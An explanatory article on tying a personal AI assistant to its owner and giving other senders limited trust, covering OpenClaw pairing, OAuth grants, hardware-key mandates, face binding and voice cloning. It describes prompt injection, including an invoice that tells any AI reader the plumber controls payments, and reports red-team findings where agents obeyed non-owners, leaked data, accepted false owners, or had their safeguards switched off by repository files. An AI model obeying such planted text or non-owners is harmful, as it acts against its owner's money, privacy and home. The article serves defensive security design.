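# Binding a personal AI assistant to its owner and assigning trust tiers to requests

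## What binding an assistant to one person involves

A personal AI assistant is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for one person, its owner. It can answer mail, book travel, buy things and, with the right connections, run other programs or household devices. It holds the owner's passwords and permissions for these tasks, but many other people can send it messages, so it needs a rule for whose requests to act on and what each person can have it do. Binding is the tie between the assistant and its owner, including the evidence it uses to recognise the owner. Trust tiers are levels that limit what the assistant will do for each person.

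### One request, four senders

Nora's assistant can read and send her email, pay bills from her bank account and unlock her front door. One afternoon it receives a message saying that a plumber is coming at three and asking it to let him in and pay the invoice he emailed that morning.

If Nora wrote the message, the assistant should carry out the whole request, perhaps after checking the amount with her. If her partner, Sam, wrote it, the assistant can open the door, because Sam lives there and has a key. Whether it should make the payment depends on what Sam and Nora have agreed, because the money is Nora's. Imran, a colleague of Nora's, has good reason to write to the assistant about meetings but no right to have it open her house. If the message came from Colin, a stranger who found the assistant's address at the bottom of a forwarded email, it is probably an attempt to get into the house.

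The wording is the same each time, so the assistant can't decide what to do from the wording alone. It needs to know who sent the message, and it needs Nora's decision about that person on file before the message arrives.

Nora is the owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines the owner as the human operator who first configures an agent, has administrative control over the environment it runs in, and can change or revoke its permissions. It defines a non-owner as any individual who interacts with the agent without that administrative authority. Sam, Imran and Colin are all non-owners, however differently Nora feels about them. It makes sense to count the plumber too, because the assistant will open his invoice and read what he wrote, even though he never addresses it.

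The provider is the company that supplies the model or service. It shapes the assistant through training and built-in constraints, and it sets limits that Nora can't lift. Nora influences the assistant through instruction files, tool permissions and settings.

A binding record is the stored data that identifies the owner. It may be an account, a cryptographic key, a sender ID on a messaging service or a line in a text file. A trust tier is attached to a person and limits what the assistant may do at that person's request. Nora might give Sam a tier that covers requests about the door and the weekly shop, and Imran one that covers requests about her free hours. Colin would get the lowest tier, which only lets him leave a message.

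### Knowing who is asking and deciding what they may have

Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that person's request may cause.

Suppose Sam asks the assistant to forward a letter from Nora's doctor. He has just unlocked his own phone with his fingerprint, and he is writing from an account that Nora registered as his. The sender is Sam beyond reasonable doubt, so authentication has succeeded. The assistant should still refuse, because Nora never gave Sam access to her medical mail.

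A system can go wrong at either step. It can treat a displayed name as proof of identity, which is why Shapira and colleagues distinguish displayed identity from verified authority. Or it can identify someone correctly and then give that person far too much authority. This second mistake is a documented risk in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares the agent's authority over its tools. If Nora let Imran message such an agent about meetings, he could also reach her files and mail through it, unless she had first restricted what the agent could access.

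OpenClaw's developers offer ways to narrow this, including named roles for teammates, but they call those roles guardrails for collaboration and don't promise that they will stop a hostile user. A gateway is the program around the model that receives messages, checks senders and runs tools. The developers support one operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per gateway, and recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. This fits Nora's household awkwardly, because Sam isn't an adversary but isn't entitled to everything she has either.

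### The five working parts

Handling the plumber message properly takes five pieces of machinery. Each depends on the output of the ones before it.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The owner's proof that an account or device is hers; her preferences; the provider's fixed limits | A binding record |
| Recognition | An incoming message, details of the channel it came through, the binding record | The sender's identity, or "unknown" |
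| Tier assignment | The sender's identity and the owner's decisions about that person | A trust tier |
| Enforcement | The tier and the action that the model proposes | The action runs, stops, or waits for approval |
| Change of the binding | A request to alter the record or somebody's tier, with proof of authority | A new record, or the old one left in place |

Setup usually happens once, and much of it relies on pairing codes and keys. It can also be informal. When OpenClaw first launches, it starts a one-time dialogue in which the user names the agent, gives it a personality and enters some basic facts about themselves.

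The assistant has to check whether each message comes from its owner. In OpenClaw, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, a small adapter for each channel converts each incoming message to a standard object with a sender, a body, any attachments and some data about the channel. A voice note becomes text before it reaches the model. Recognition depends on the sender field, which is much more reliable on some channels than on others.

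Once the assistant has identified Sam as the person asking, finding the tier can be as simple as looking Sam up in a list, though calculating the tiers in that list may be more complicated. The list also needs a tier for anyone it doesn't name. If Nora never decides what strangers may ask for, the software's default applies.

OpenClaw's developers recommend deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and addressing the model last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate it. Ordinary code outside the model therefore handles most of the enforcement.

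A request to change the binding is the most powerful kind, because anyone who can rewrite the binding record can make the assistant treat them as Nora. Such a request should therefore require stronger proof than a request to open the door. OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, and it is hard to see an alternative. Nora will have legitimate reasons to change the binding, such as replacing her phone or Sam moving out.

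An error in one step passes to the later steps undetected. If the recognition step misidentifies Colin as Nora, the tier assignment step will look up Nora's tier and the enforcement step will unlock the door, even though both are working correctly.

An assistant also acts when nobody is asking. By default, OpenClaw's gateway wakes the agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist, and it can run scheduled jobs, such as a morning briefing at seven. There is no sender to recognise, so the authority has to come from whoever wrote the checklist, normally Nora. But Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent can edit its own files, including its operating instructions, during a conversation. A checklist item may therefore have started as somebody else's remark.

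### How the assistant is built

The language model at the centre takes in text and produces text. It can't send an email or open a lock by itself. The gateway passes it the incoming message, and when the model's output calls for an action, the gateway runs the matching tool: a mail program, a browser, a payment service. Memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations. Profile files are short documents that describe the assistant, its rules and its owner. OpenClaw has several. Its *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions and SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, while NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes USER.md as the place for information about the human the agent assists. So the line that names Nora as owner may be in the same plain text file as her taste in restaurants.

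Before the model runs, the software combines these pieces into one long text. Sources differ on which files it includes automatically. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenClaw inserts the instructions, persona, tool notes, identity card and user profile on every turn. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page about agents of the same type, says that only the instructions and tool notes are inserted this way, and that the agent opens the persona and memory files on its first action because the instructions tell it to. The difference hardly matters for binding, because either way the owner's rules end up in the same text as the message that the assistant is supposed to judge by them.

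A banking app keeps instructions separate from data. The "pay" button triggers code, while the reference on a payment is only text to display. If somebody sends Nora £5 with the reference "now send £500 back", the app shows those words and does nothing about them. A language model receives Nora's standing rules, Sam's message and the plumber's invoice as the same kind of material, and has to infer from wording and position which parts to act on. Developers label the parts and train models to take the labels into account. This makes a model more likely to treat each part correctly but doesn't guarantee it, so it isn't enough to secure the assistant.

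The resulting failure is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in a message, file or web page as an instruction. Suppose the plumber writes in his invoice, to any AI that reads it, that his firm now manages the household's payments. Nora asks the assistant to open the invoice. The assistant has correctly recognized her, and she has the highest trust tier, but the claim comes from the plumber, who has no authority over her money. A gateway that checks only the senders of messages would let the claim through.

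OpenClaw's developers don't count prompt injection on its own as a vulnerability, and they close reports of it unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can reach). This is reasonable, because nobody can promise that a model will never misread a text, and it is better to limit what a misreading can do. But the approach depends on how good those limits are. For a single trusted operator, OpenClaw by default lets the agent run commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which leaves rather little outside the model to catch its mistakes.

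Most failures are cruder. The developers describe them as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." In a study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The failures included agents obeying non-owners, giving away sensitive information and accepting a false owner identity. The set-up was permissive, since the agents could run any command, in some cases with full administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers were looking for single examples of failure, so their study establishes that these failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often they would happen to Nora.

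### The personal agents of 2026

OpenClaw can run commands, read and write files, use network services and, given access to a messaging channel, message anyone. Until recently, assistants with this much access were mostly for people who liked to tinker. OpenClaw still suits them best, but anyone can install it. On a personal computer, it can by default access all the files, credentials and services on the machine, so Shapira and colleagues put theirs on isolated virtual machines.

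Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Each Muse has its own cloud computer and browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms, make purchases and work in the apps that a person connects. The user chooses whether Muse may only read mail or also send it.

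OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported that dots went first to the Pro and Business Premium plans and that users could give them work by text, Slack or Microsoft Teams. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that the expansion was worldwide and included the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which the September launch had left out. Users on personal plans must be 18 or older, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

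A dot also has its own cloud computer. According to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), from there it can access an inbox that the user connects, website logins saved in a password manager if the user permits it and, in the United States, a wallet for purchases that the user approves one by one. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into an email thread about scheduling a meeting. Everyone else on that thread will then be able to send text to the dot.

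## Setting up the tie between owner and assistant

An assistant can't pick out Nora's messages until somebody has created a binding record to compare them with. The five main ways to create one are for Nora to log in to an account, approve a messaging account, fill in a profile file, sign with a key that never leaves her phone, or present her face. OpenClaw combines a list of approved messaging accounts with a profile file, but only the list provides any security.

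### Logging in to an account

Nora sets up one of OpenAI's dots by signing in to ChatGPT and creating it. The account she signed in with is the evidence that the dot is hers. Strictly, the dot is tied to an account and a workspace. OpenAI advises Plus subscribers who can't find their dot to check that they have signed in to the right account and are using their personal workspace. Members of a company's workspace can also create one personal dot there, but an Enterprise administrator can opt the workspace out, so Nora's employer could decide whether she has a dot at work.

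The binding record is the account data on OpenAI's servers, so Nora has no file to protect or back up and relies on OpenAI to keep the record safe. To impersonate her, someone would need her login details, a device where she is already signed in, or a way through account recovery.

A login identifies an account, which more than one person may be using. Dots start with context from ChatGPT's memory. If Sam has borrowed Nora's login for months to plan meals, her new dot will start with facts about both of them mixed together, and the login won't show which of them is typing. An effective remedy is for Sam to get his own account.

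Each additional way to reach a dot also adds to the binding record. Since October 2026, Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to text their dots through Google Messages or iMessage (Sood, 2026, *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*). To route Nora's texts to her dot, the service has to link her phone number to her account. Someone who took over her number might be able to send the dot requests without her password, unless the service made a further check.

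### Approving a messaging account

OpenClaw identifies people by their accounts on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Pairing adds a new account to the list of accounts it accepts messages from.

Suppose Sam writes to Nora's assistant on Telegram for the first time. Under the default policy in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the gateway sends him a code and ignores his message without passing it to the model, so Sam cannot talk the assistant into letting him in. The code has eight uppercase characters, leaves out the easily confused 0, O, 1 and I, and expires after an hour. The gateway holds at most three waiting requests per channel and ignores any others until one expires or Nora approves one.

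Nora then goes to the machine that runs the gateway, lists the waiting requests and types a command that approves Sam's code. The gateway writes his Telegram ID to an allowlist file in its credentials folder. Each channel has its own file, so approving Sam on Telegram doesn't approve him on WhatsApp. Group chats also have separate allowlists, so approval for direct messages doesn't cover them.

The gateway gives a code to whoever writes to it, so nobody needs to guess one, even though there are about a trillion possible codes if each of the eight characters can be any of the 32 remaining letters and digits. The code helps Nora match a request to a person. If Sam reads his code out to her in the kitchen, she knows that the waiting request with that code is his. If she approves an unfamiliar request because she expected Sam to write at about that time, she may have let Colin in.

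The limit of three requests stops strangers from filling the list with hundreds of entries, but three strangers could still keep Sam out for up to an hour. Nora can prevent this by adding his sender ID to the allowlist herself.

If the gateway has no owner on record, the first approval also makes the approved sender the "command owner", with an entry such as telegram:123456789. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the command owner can run owner-only commands, including the configuration command, and can approve dangerous actions. Later approvals never add or replace an owner. This is convenient if Nora sets up the assistant alone and pairs her own phone first. But if she first approves Sam to test whether pairing works, the gateway records Sam as the owner. She can prevent this by setting the owner explicitly, and OpenClaw has a diagnostic command that warns when no owner is on record. On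 WhatsApp, the setup program asks for a phone number and uses it to fill in both the allowlist and the owner.

An impostor therefore has three ways in. They can take control of Nora's messaging account, persuade her to approve a code, or get access to the gateway machine and approve themselves. The last is the most serious, because the whole record is stored in files on that machine.

Nora can replace pairing with a stricter or looser policy. One setting blocks unknown senders without offering them a code, and another ignores all direct messages. An open setting lets anybody write to the assistant, but the gateway accepts this setting only if the allowlist also contains an asterisk, which stands for everyone. This makes it hard to open an assistant to the public by accident. But OpenClaw's slash commands, which control the program directly, normally follow the channel's allowlist too. An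 asterisk or an empty list therefore effectively opens them to everyone on that channel, unless Nora has set a separate list for commands.

Approving a second person also changes what the assistant remembers in each conversation. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into a single session, so Nora can begin a conversation on her laptop and continue it on her phone. If she approves Sam without changing this setting, his messages join the same session. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender when several people can write to the assistant, and its security audit flags the shared session.

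Phones and computers that connect directly to the gateway use a different kind of pairing. The setup code for a new phone contains the gateway's address and a short-lived token, and OpenClaw advises people to treat it like a password while it is valid. Nora still has to approve the device. If the phone later requests wider access, the gateway keeps the old permissions and creates a new request for her to review.

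### Describing the owner in a profile file

The dialogue at OpenClaw's first launch creates a second record of the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping*, the agent writes what it learns to three files on the gateway machine, including USER.md, which holds the owner's profile.

One version of the script, in OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, suggests that the agent start with "Hey. I just came online. Who am I? Who are you?" The agent has nothing to check the answer against. A newer version from OpenClaw tells the agent to finish any real work in the user's first message before introductions, and describes the file as "a ritual, not a gate". Doing the work first is sensible as long as the gateway has already checked the sender, because without that check the agent would work for whoever wrote to it first.

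OpenClaw's *USER template* has fields for the owner's name, form of address, pronouns, time zone and notes, with room below for what the person cares about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh. It has no field for a key, password or sender ID. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, OpenClaw inserts the completed file into the model's standing instructions on the first turn of each new session. It shortens large files, so a rule at the bottom of a long profile may never reach the model.

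Nora's profile might read: "Name: Nora. Works in publishing. Hates phone calls." This helps the assistant write in a tone she likes, but the assistant can't use it to tell whether she wrote a particular message, because many people know these facts and anybody can type her name. Adding "Nora is the owner and only she may approve payments" gives the model a correct rule but no way to apply it. A secret phrase would not help much either, because the model would have it in context during every conversation, including those with other people, and somebody might get the model to repeat it.

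An impostor can pass as Nora with only a way to reach the model and some idea of how she writes. With OpenClaw's default settings, the allowlist keeps Colin from doing this by direct message. Once Nora has approved Sam or Imran, though, it doesn't stop them from claiming to be her or to speak for her. The next section describes tests of such claims. Anyone who can edit the file can put their own name in it instead of pretending to be Nora.

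The profile becomes useful once other software has identified the sender. The gateway can match a Telegram ID to Nora and label the message as hers for the model. The profile then supplies what the assistant should know about her.

### Lending authority with a scope and an expiry date

Account logins, allowlists and profiles help the assistant recognise Nora, but they don't help her bank decide whether a program is really acting for her. Nora could give the assistant her banking password, but then the bank couldn't tell the two apart, and the assistant could do everything she can.

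Web services have had a better arrangement for years. The OpenID Connect protocol lets one service confirm a user's identity to another, and the OAuth framework lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. With OAuth, the program receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. The token has a limited lifetime and a scope, which lists what the program may do. Nora could give her assistant a token that lets it read her calendar for a week. The calendar service would refuse if the assistant tried to delete a meeting or to read the calendar two weeks later.

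South and colleagues proposed extending this to AI agents in *Authenticated delegation and authorized AI agents* (2025), using OAuth and OpenID Connect to carry an authenticated grant, with a scope, from a person to an agent. Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), describes such proposals as linking users, agents and permission scopes. With such a grant, the bank could see that the request comes from Nora's assistant and that she authorised the assistant to pay bills and nothing else.

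Zhou and Zhang distinguish grants from approvals. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, for example "You may pay household bills under £100 until June." An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant, for example "Yes, pay the plumber £140."

Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a model chooses the scope of a grant by comparing the task with the available permissions. Cryptography can then ensure that each further hand-over only narrows the grant, but it can't ensure that the original choice was a good one. If the model decides that paying a plumber requires access to all of Nora's accounts, the later checks will enforce a scope that is far too wide.

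It also matters who holds the token. Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026) point out in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* that conventional tokens record what they permit, but not which agent may act, when, or for what task. An agent might pass its token to another agent that Nora has never heard of. Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

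Many agent tools don't use OAuth. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In that analysis, 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A fixed key usually has no expiry date and may permit far more than the task requires.

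### Signing with a key held in hardware

Public-key signing lets a device prove it holds a secret without sending the secret to anyone. The device creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on a piece of data. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature, but they can't feasibly work out the private key or produce new signatures.

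A passkey is a key pair of this kind for a single website. When Nora registers, the site stores her public key and her phone keeps the private one, often in a chip designed to prevent copying. When she logs in, the site sends a random challenge. Her phone asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN, signs the challenge and returns the signature. Each login uses a new challenge, so an old signature can't be reused. If someone breaks into the website, they find only public keys. Because the browser supplies the site's address, a fake banking site can't collect a signature that the real bank would accept.

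Agents can't use passkeys directly because a passkey needs a human gesture every time. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is a design for giving agents similar protection while a person controls what they may do. Ganesan designed it for coding agents, but it could also work for household bills if Nora's bank supported it.

The central component is the authenticator, a program that runs separately from the agent and holds its keys in secure hardware. Ganesan treats the agent as untrusted. The model can request an action, but it can't access the keys or choose the address for which the authenticator signs. The software that launches the agent and manages its network connections supplies that address, as a browser does for a passkey.

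Setting up the assistant to pay bills would begin with a registration request to the bank, which replies with a random value. The authenticator creates a key pair for only this agent and this bank, and produces evidence of how well the hardware protects it. It then shows Nora a plain-language draft of a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. The mandate identifies the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. It also specifies whether the agent may hand part of the task to another agent, which can only receive a narrower mandate. Nora signs with her ordinary passkey, on the same computer or on her phone. The bank checks the hardware evidence, her signature and the mandate, then stores the agent's public key with her account so that she can revoke it separately.

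The binding record is therefore split across three places. The bank has the agent's public key and the mandate, the machine that runs the assistant has the agent's private key, and Nora's phone has the passkey that connects both to her. Ganesan recommends a passkey that stays on one device, because many passkeys synchronise across a person's devices.

After this, the assistant can make routine payments without disturbing Nora. The authenticator checks each one against the mandate and signs it. If the mandate requires approval for payments over £100, the plumber's £140 invoice triggers a step-up check. The authenticator sends a summary of the payment to Nora's phone, and her passkey signs a digest of the request. Her approval covers only this payment, so nobody can reuse it for another. Because she approves it on her own device, the process is the same whether the assistant runs on her laptop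 or in a data centre.

Services can also set rules based on how well the hardware protects the agent's key. The design has four levels of protection, from a key held in ordinary software up to hardware that also isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. A bank could require a dedicated security chip for payments but accept a software key for reading a balance.

To approve a large payment in Nora's name, an impostor would need her passkey device and the means to unlock it. Small payments are easier because the authenticator signs routine actions based on the mandate alone, so someone who can mislead the assistant can get it to make payments within her limits. The bank can verify from the key that it is dealing with Nora's assistant, but not that Nora wanted the bill paid.

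Ganesan applied the design, on paper, to five security incidents from 2025 and 2026 and judged that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In the Nx incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The design keeps keys in hardware, so there would have been none on disk to collect. The Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through the software those developers maintained. The design would have required a person to approve each publication. In the "Comment and Control" attacks, text in the title of a proposed code change led several coding agents to leak secrets. Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked these too, because the agents' environment would have contained no secrets and their mandates would not have let them fetch any.

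The two "contained" incidents would still have gone partly wrong. In one, an agent read a malicious issue report on GitHub and copied the contents of private repositories into a public one. A mandate would have limited the agent to a list of named repositories, but the agent could still have misused anything on the list. The other was a group of exploits in which files in a repository switched off an agent's own safeguards. The files could not have switched off the authenticator, because it runs outside the agent.

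These are one researcher's judgments about a system that nobody has built. Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different kinds of failure, so "three out of five" isn't an estimate of how many attacks the design would stop. The verdicts also assume that mandates are sensible and that people read what they approve. Ganesan acknowledges that frequent requests can cause approval fatigue and that only user studies can show whether people review them carefully. If Nora gets ten prompts a day, she may well start approving them without looking. An attacker with administrator rights on her computer couldn't copy the keys, but could defeat the software check that stops other programs from asking for signatures.

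### Binding a task to the owner's face

A passkey shows that somebody unlocked Nora's phone, but that could be Sam, who might know her PIN. Benjamin and colleagues try to tie each delegated task to the owner's body instead, in a framework called BIND. They tested it with faces, though it could use other biometric traits.

Nora first enrols with an identity provider, which stores a template, a string of bits computed from her face. When she gives the assistant a task, it works out what permissions it needs and shows her its ID and this scope. Her device takes a fresh picture of her face and combines it with the ID and scope to make a delegation token, which the assistant carries. Benjamin and colleagues write this as a binding function Φ, where b′ is the fresh sample, a is the agent's ID, s is the scope and D is the token:

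D = Φ(b′, a, s)

When the assistant wants to act, it presents the token to the identity provider. A de-binding function Ω tries to recover the agent's ID and scope by using Nora's stored template, b:

Ω(D, b) = (a, s) if d(b, b′) ≤ η, and ⊥ otherwise

Here d is the distance between the two face samples, η is the largest distance that counts as a match, and ⊥ stands for a useless result. So a single operation both checks that the face is Nora's and reveals what she authorised.

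Two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same bits, but an ordinary encryption key fails if even one bit is wrong. BIND therefore uses fuzzy commitment, an existing technique that relies on error-correcting codes. These codes add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can correct a limited number of errors.

In a toy version, suppose the agent's ID and scope come to two bits, 10. Repeating each bit three times gives 111000. Nora's fresh picture gives 101101. The device compares the two strings, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and puts the result, 010101, into the token. Her stored template is 101001, which differs from the fresh picture in one place because the light was different. The identity provider compares the template with 010101 in the same way and gets 111100. A majority vote within each group of three gives 10, the original message. If Colin made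 a token from his own face, 011010, and claimed to be Nora, the same steps would give 01. This would not match the digest of the original message, which the token also contains, so the provider would reject the token.

The real version uses a message of at least 1,024 bits and a much better code, which turns these into 3,072 bits and can repair errors in roughly 14% of them. The device encrypts the ID and scope before binding them, so the identity provider can confirm that the message is intact but can't read it. The identity provider passes the message to a separate token service, which decrypts it and issues the credentials for the task. The identity provider records which person gave the authorisation and the token service records which agent received it, so an auditor can use both logs to trace an action back to a human.

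Bringing ordinary face recognition within that 14% takes some mathematics. A recognition network turns a picture into 512 numbers and measures how alike two pictures are by their cosine similarity, ψ, which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose that it treats 0.3 as the cut-off for "same person". If BIND converted the numbers straight into bits, two pictures at the cut-off would disagree on about 40% of them. It therefore adds the same random vector, multiplied by a factor λ, to both sets of numbers, which makes the two more alike. For a code that can repair a fraction τ of the bits, the right factor is:

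λ = √[(cos πτ − ψ) / (1 − cos πτ)]

With ψ = 0.3 and τ = 0.14, λ is about 2.5, and two pictures at the cut-off disagree on 14% of their bits, the most the code can repair. A code that repairs only 8% needs a λ of about 4.6. The added vector also makes strangers' faces look more alike, so a weaker code raises the risk of accepting the wrong person.

The researchers tested the scheme on three standard collections of face photographs, with three recognition networks. The true match rate is the share of genuine pairs that BIND accepts, and the false match rate is the share of pairs from different people that it wrongly accepts. Their headline result, a true match rate of 96% with no false matches, comes from one network on one collection, with the shortest token. The same network and settings gave these true match rates overall:

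| Photographs | 1,024-bit token | 2,048-bit token | 4,096-bit token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFP-FF (frontal faces) | 96.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| LFW-a (varied poses and lighting) | 93.3% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| Multi-PIE (controlled changes of pose, expression and lighting) | 89.2% | 88.4% | 75.5% |

The false match rate was zero in every cell except the shortest token on LFW-a, where it was 0.12%. It reached 7.8% under the least favourable settings, with a code that repairs fewer errors. A 96% true match rate means that Nora would have to retry about once every 25 tasks, which is tolerable. The zero false match rate calls for more caution, because all the rates for the frontal faces are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests only 500 comparisons. Finding no errors in 500 comparisons is compatible with a true rate of about one in 170, which would be poor for a lock on a bank account.

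Benjamin and colleagues list three threats that any such framework must withstand. An attacker might invent a false user or agent identity, use a genuine token for a different agent or user, or tamper with a token on its way to the service, for example to widen its scope. The digest and the encrypted agent ID partly address these threats, and the scope can include a time limit or a one-time value to prevent reuse. However, the researchers leave a rigorous security analysis to future work, and their experiments measured how well the system matches photographs without testing its resistance to attack.

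An impostor would need a close enough copy of Nora's face data and her personal transformation key, which holds the random values from the conversion step. Anyone with both could make tokens in her name, because the rest of the process relies on public keys. The researchers' tests assumed that the transformation key had already leaked. That is properly cautious, but it means that only the face data protects her, and her face appears in her friends' holiday photos. A real system would need to check that a live person is in front of the camera, which the experiments didn't do. The identity provider also stores her template unencrypted by default. The researchers suggest protecting it with "cancelable" biometrics, which store a transformed version that the provider can replace after a leak.

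BIND also requires a lot of effort from the owner. If an assistant divides a task among several other agents while working on it, each of them has to get a new token from her. Benjamin and colleagues suggest reserving the procedure for critical tasks, which seems right, since few people would want to photograph themselves every time their assistant buys groceries.

### Choosing between them

Of the five methods, only account logins, messaging pairing and profile files come with the assistants that Nora can install today. Passkeys are widely available for logging in, but the Agent Authenticator exists only as a design and BIND only as a research prototype. Nora could also combine methods by talking to her assistant through a paired messaging account, keeping her preferences in a profile and using a passkey to approve anything expensive. A thief who took over her Telegram account could then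 chat with the assistant but not empty her bank account.

| Way of binding | Strength of proof | Effort for the owner | If the secret or trait leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | As strong as the login; anyone at a signed-in device passes | Low: sign in and create the assistant | The owner changes her password and ends open sessions |
| Messaging pairing | Shows control of a messaging account, if the owner checked whose code she approved | Moderate: run a gateway and approve each sender | A pairing code is useless without approval; a hijacked account works until the owner removes it from the allowlist |
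| Profile file | None | Low: one short conversation | The file should hold no secrets, but its details make the owner easier to imitate |
| Hardware key with a signed mandate | Strong for actions that need approval; weaker for routine ones | Moderate: sign each mandate and approve risky actions | Nobody should be able to copy the key; a thief who can unlock the device can use it until the owner revokes it |
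| Face binding (BIND) | Promising in small tests of matching; unproven against attack | High: a new picture for each delegated task | The owner can't change her face; the provider can replace a transformed template, but not an untransformed one |

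## Recognising the owner when a request arrives

Once Nora has set up her assistant, it has a binding record to compare new messages with. For most requests, it has to rely on whatever evidence comes with the message, because she would soon stop using the assistant if it demanded a fresh passkey signature or a picture of her face every time.

### The evidence in a single message

Suppose the assistant receives the message "Pay the plumber £140." Several kinds of evidence might help it decide whether Nora sent the message. The table lists the hardest to fake first.

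| Evidence | What it shows | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in session | The request comes from a device or browser where somebody logged in as Nora | Her signed-in device, or a copy of the session data on it |
| Fixed sender ID | The request comes from the messaging account she registered | Control of that account |
| Voice | The speaker sounds like her recordings | A short sample of her speech and a cloning tool |
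| Writing style | The message reads like her other messages | A few of those messages to imitate |
| Display name | The account holder chose the name "Nora" | A change in the profile settings |
| Claim in the text | The writer typed "This is Nora" | A way to send the message |

The first two are about equally strong, though a lot depends on the channel. Telegram supplies the sender's ID, while the sender of an email can forge the address unless the receiving mail system checks it.

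Evidence is useful if Nora's messages carry it and an impostor's don't. Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers, with e for the evidence:

odds that Nora sent it, given e = odds before seeing e × P(e | Nora) / P(e | impostor)

Suppose the odds that a message is from Nora start even. Her messages nearly always carry the display name "Nora", but an impostor would choose the same name, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay even. Her messages also always carry her fixed Telegram ID. If one impostor in a thousand takes over her account, the ratio for the ID is 1,000, and the odds rise to 1,000 to 1. The figures are invented, but they show why a claim that anyone can easily make is almost no evidence of who sent the message.

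Multiplying the ratios for all six kinds together would be a mistake, because signs that seem to agree may all come from one theft. Someone who takes over Nora's Telegram account gets her ID and display name at once, along with years of her messages to copy her style from.

### Who is typing an hour later

When Nora signs in to a web service, the service checks her password or passkey and gives her browser a session token, a long random string. The browser sends the token with every later request, and the service checks only the token. If Nora goes out and Sam sits down at her laptop, his messages carry the same token as hers. The token is good evidence that Nora signed in, but it doesn't show who is using the laptop now.

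Messaging accounts have the same gap, and it is often much longer. Nora may have logged in to Telegram on her phone last year. The sender ID on today's message shows that it came from her account, but only the phone's lock screen prevents someone else who picks up the phone from using that account.

Shorter sessions narrow the gap, but they make the owner log in more often, which is tiresome with an assistant she messages all day. It makes more sense to accept the earlier login for small requests and ask for new proof of identity before a risky action.

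### Recognising a voice

A home speaker can check the voice in every request, so in principle it can notice when somebody else starts talking. Google's version of this feature is Voice Match. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, each voice profile belongs to one Google Account, and a shared speaker that recognises Nora can give her "personal results" about her calendar, her commute and her day. If she turns Voice Match off for her account, Google also turns off personal results on her speaker. She can turn them back on without Voice Match, but the speaker then no longer checks that the voice is hers before giving them.

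Some requests, such as playing music, stay open to everyone in the room. When a guest asks for music, the speaker uses the default music service of the first person who set up Voice Match in that home. This is reasonable for music, but open access is riskier for email and payments. GearBrain quotes a Google warning from the Google Assistant era that someone with a similar voice might get access to both.

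Speaker-recognition software compares recordings much as face recognition compares pictures, and accepts the speaker if the similarity is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off keeps out more strangers but rejects the owner more often when she has a cold. Developers typically choose the cut-off by testing the software on recordings of real people. A cloned voice is a different problem because a cloning tool is meant to reproduce the features that the software measures.

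Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tuned a speaker-verification model so strictly that it would accept only 0.01% of impostors using their own voices. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools, giving each tool 20 minutes of real speech per person. The model accepted 43% of the clones from one tool, 56% from another and 83% from the third. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 0.01% figure, but Nora couldn't use it to judge how well the model rejects clones.

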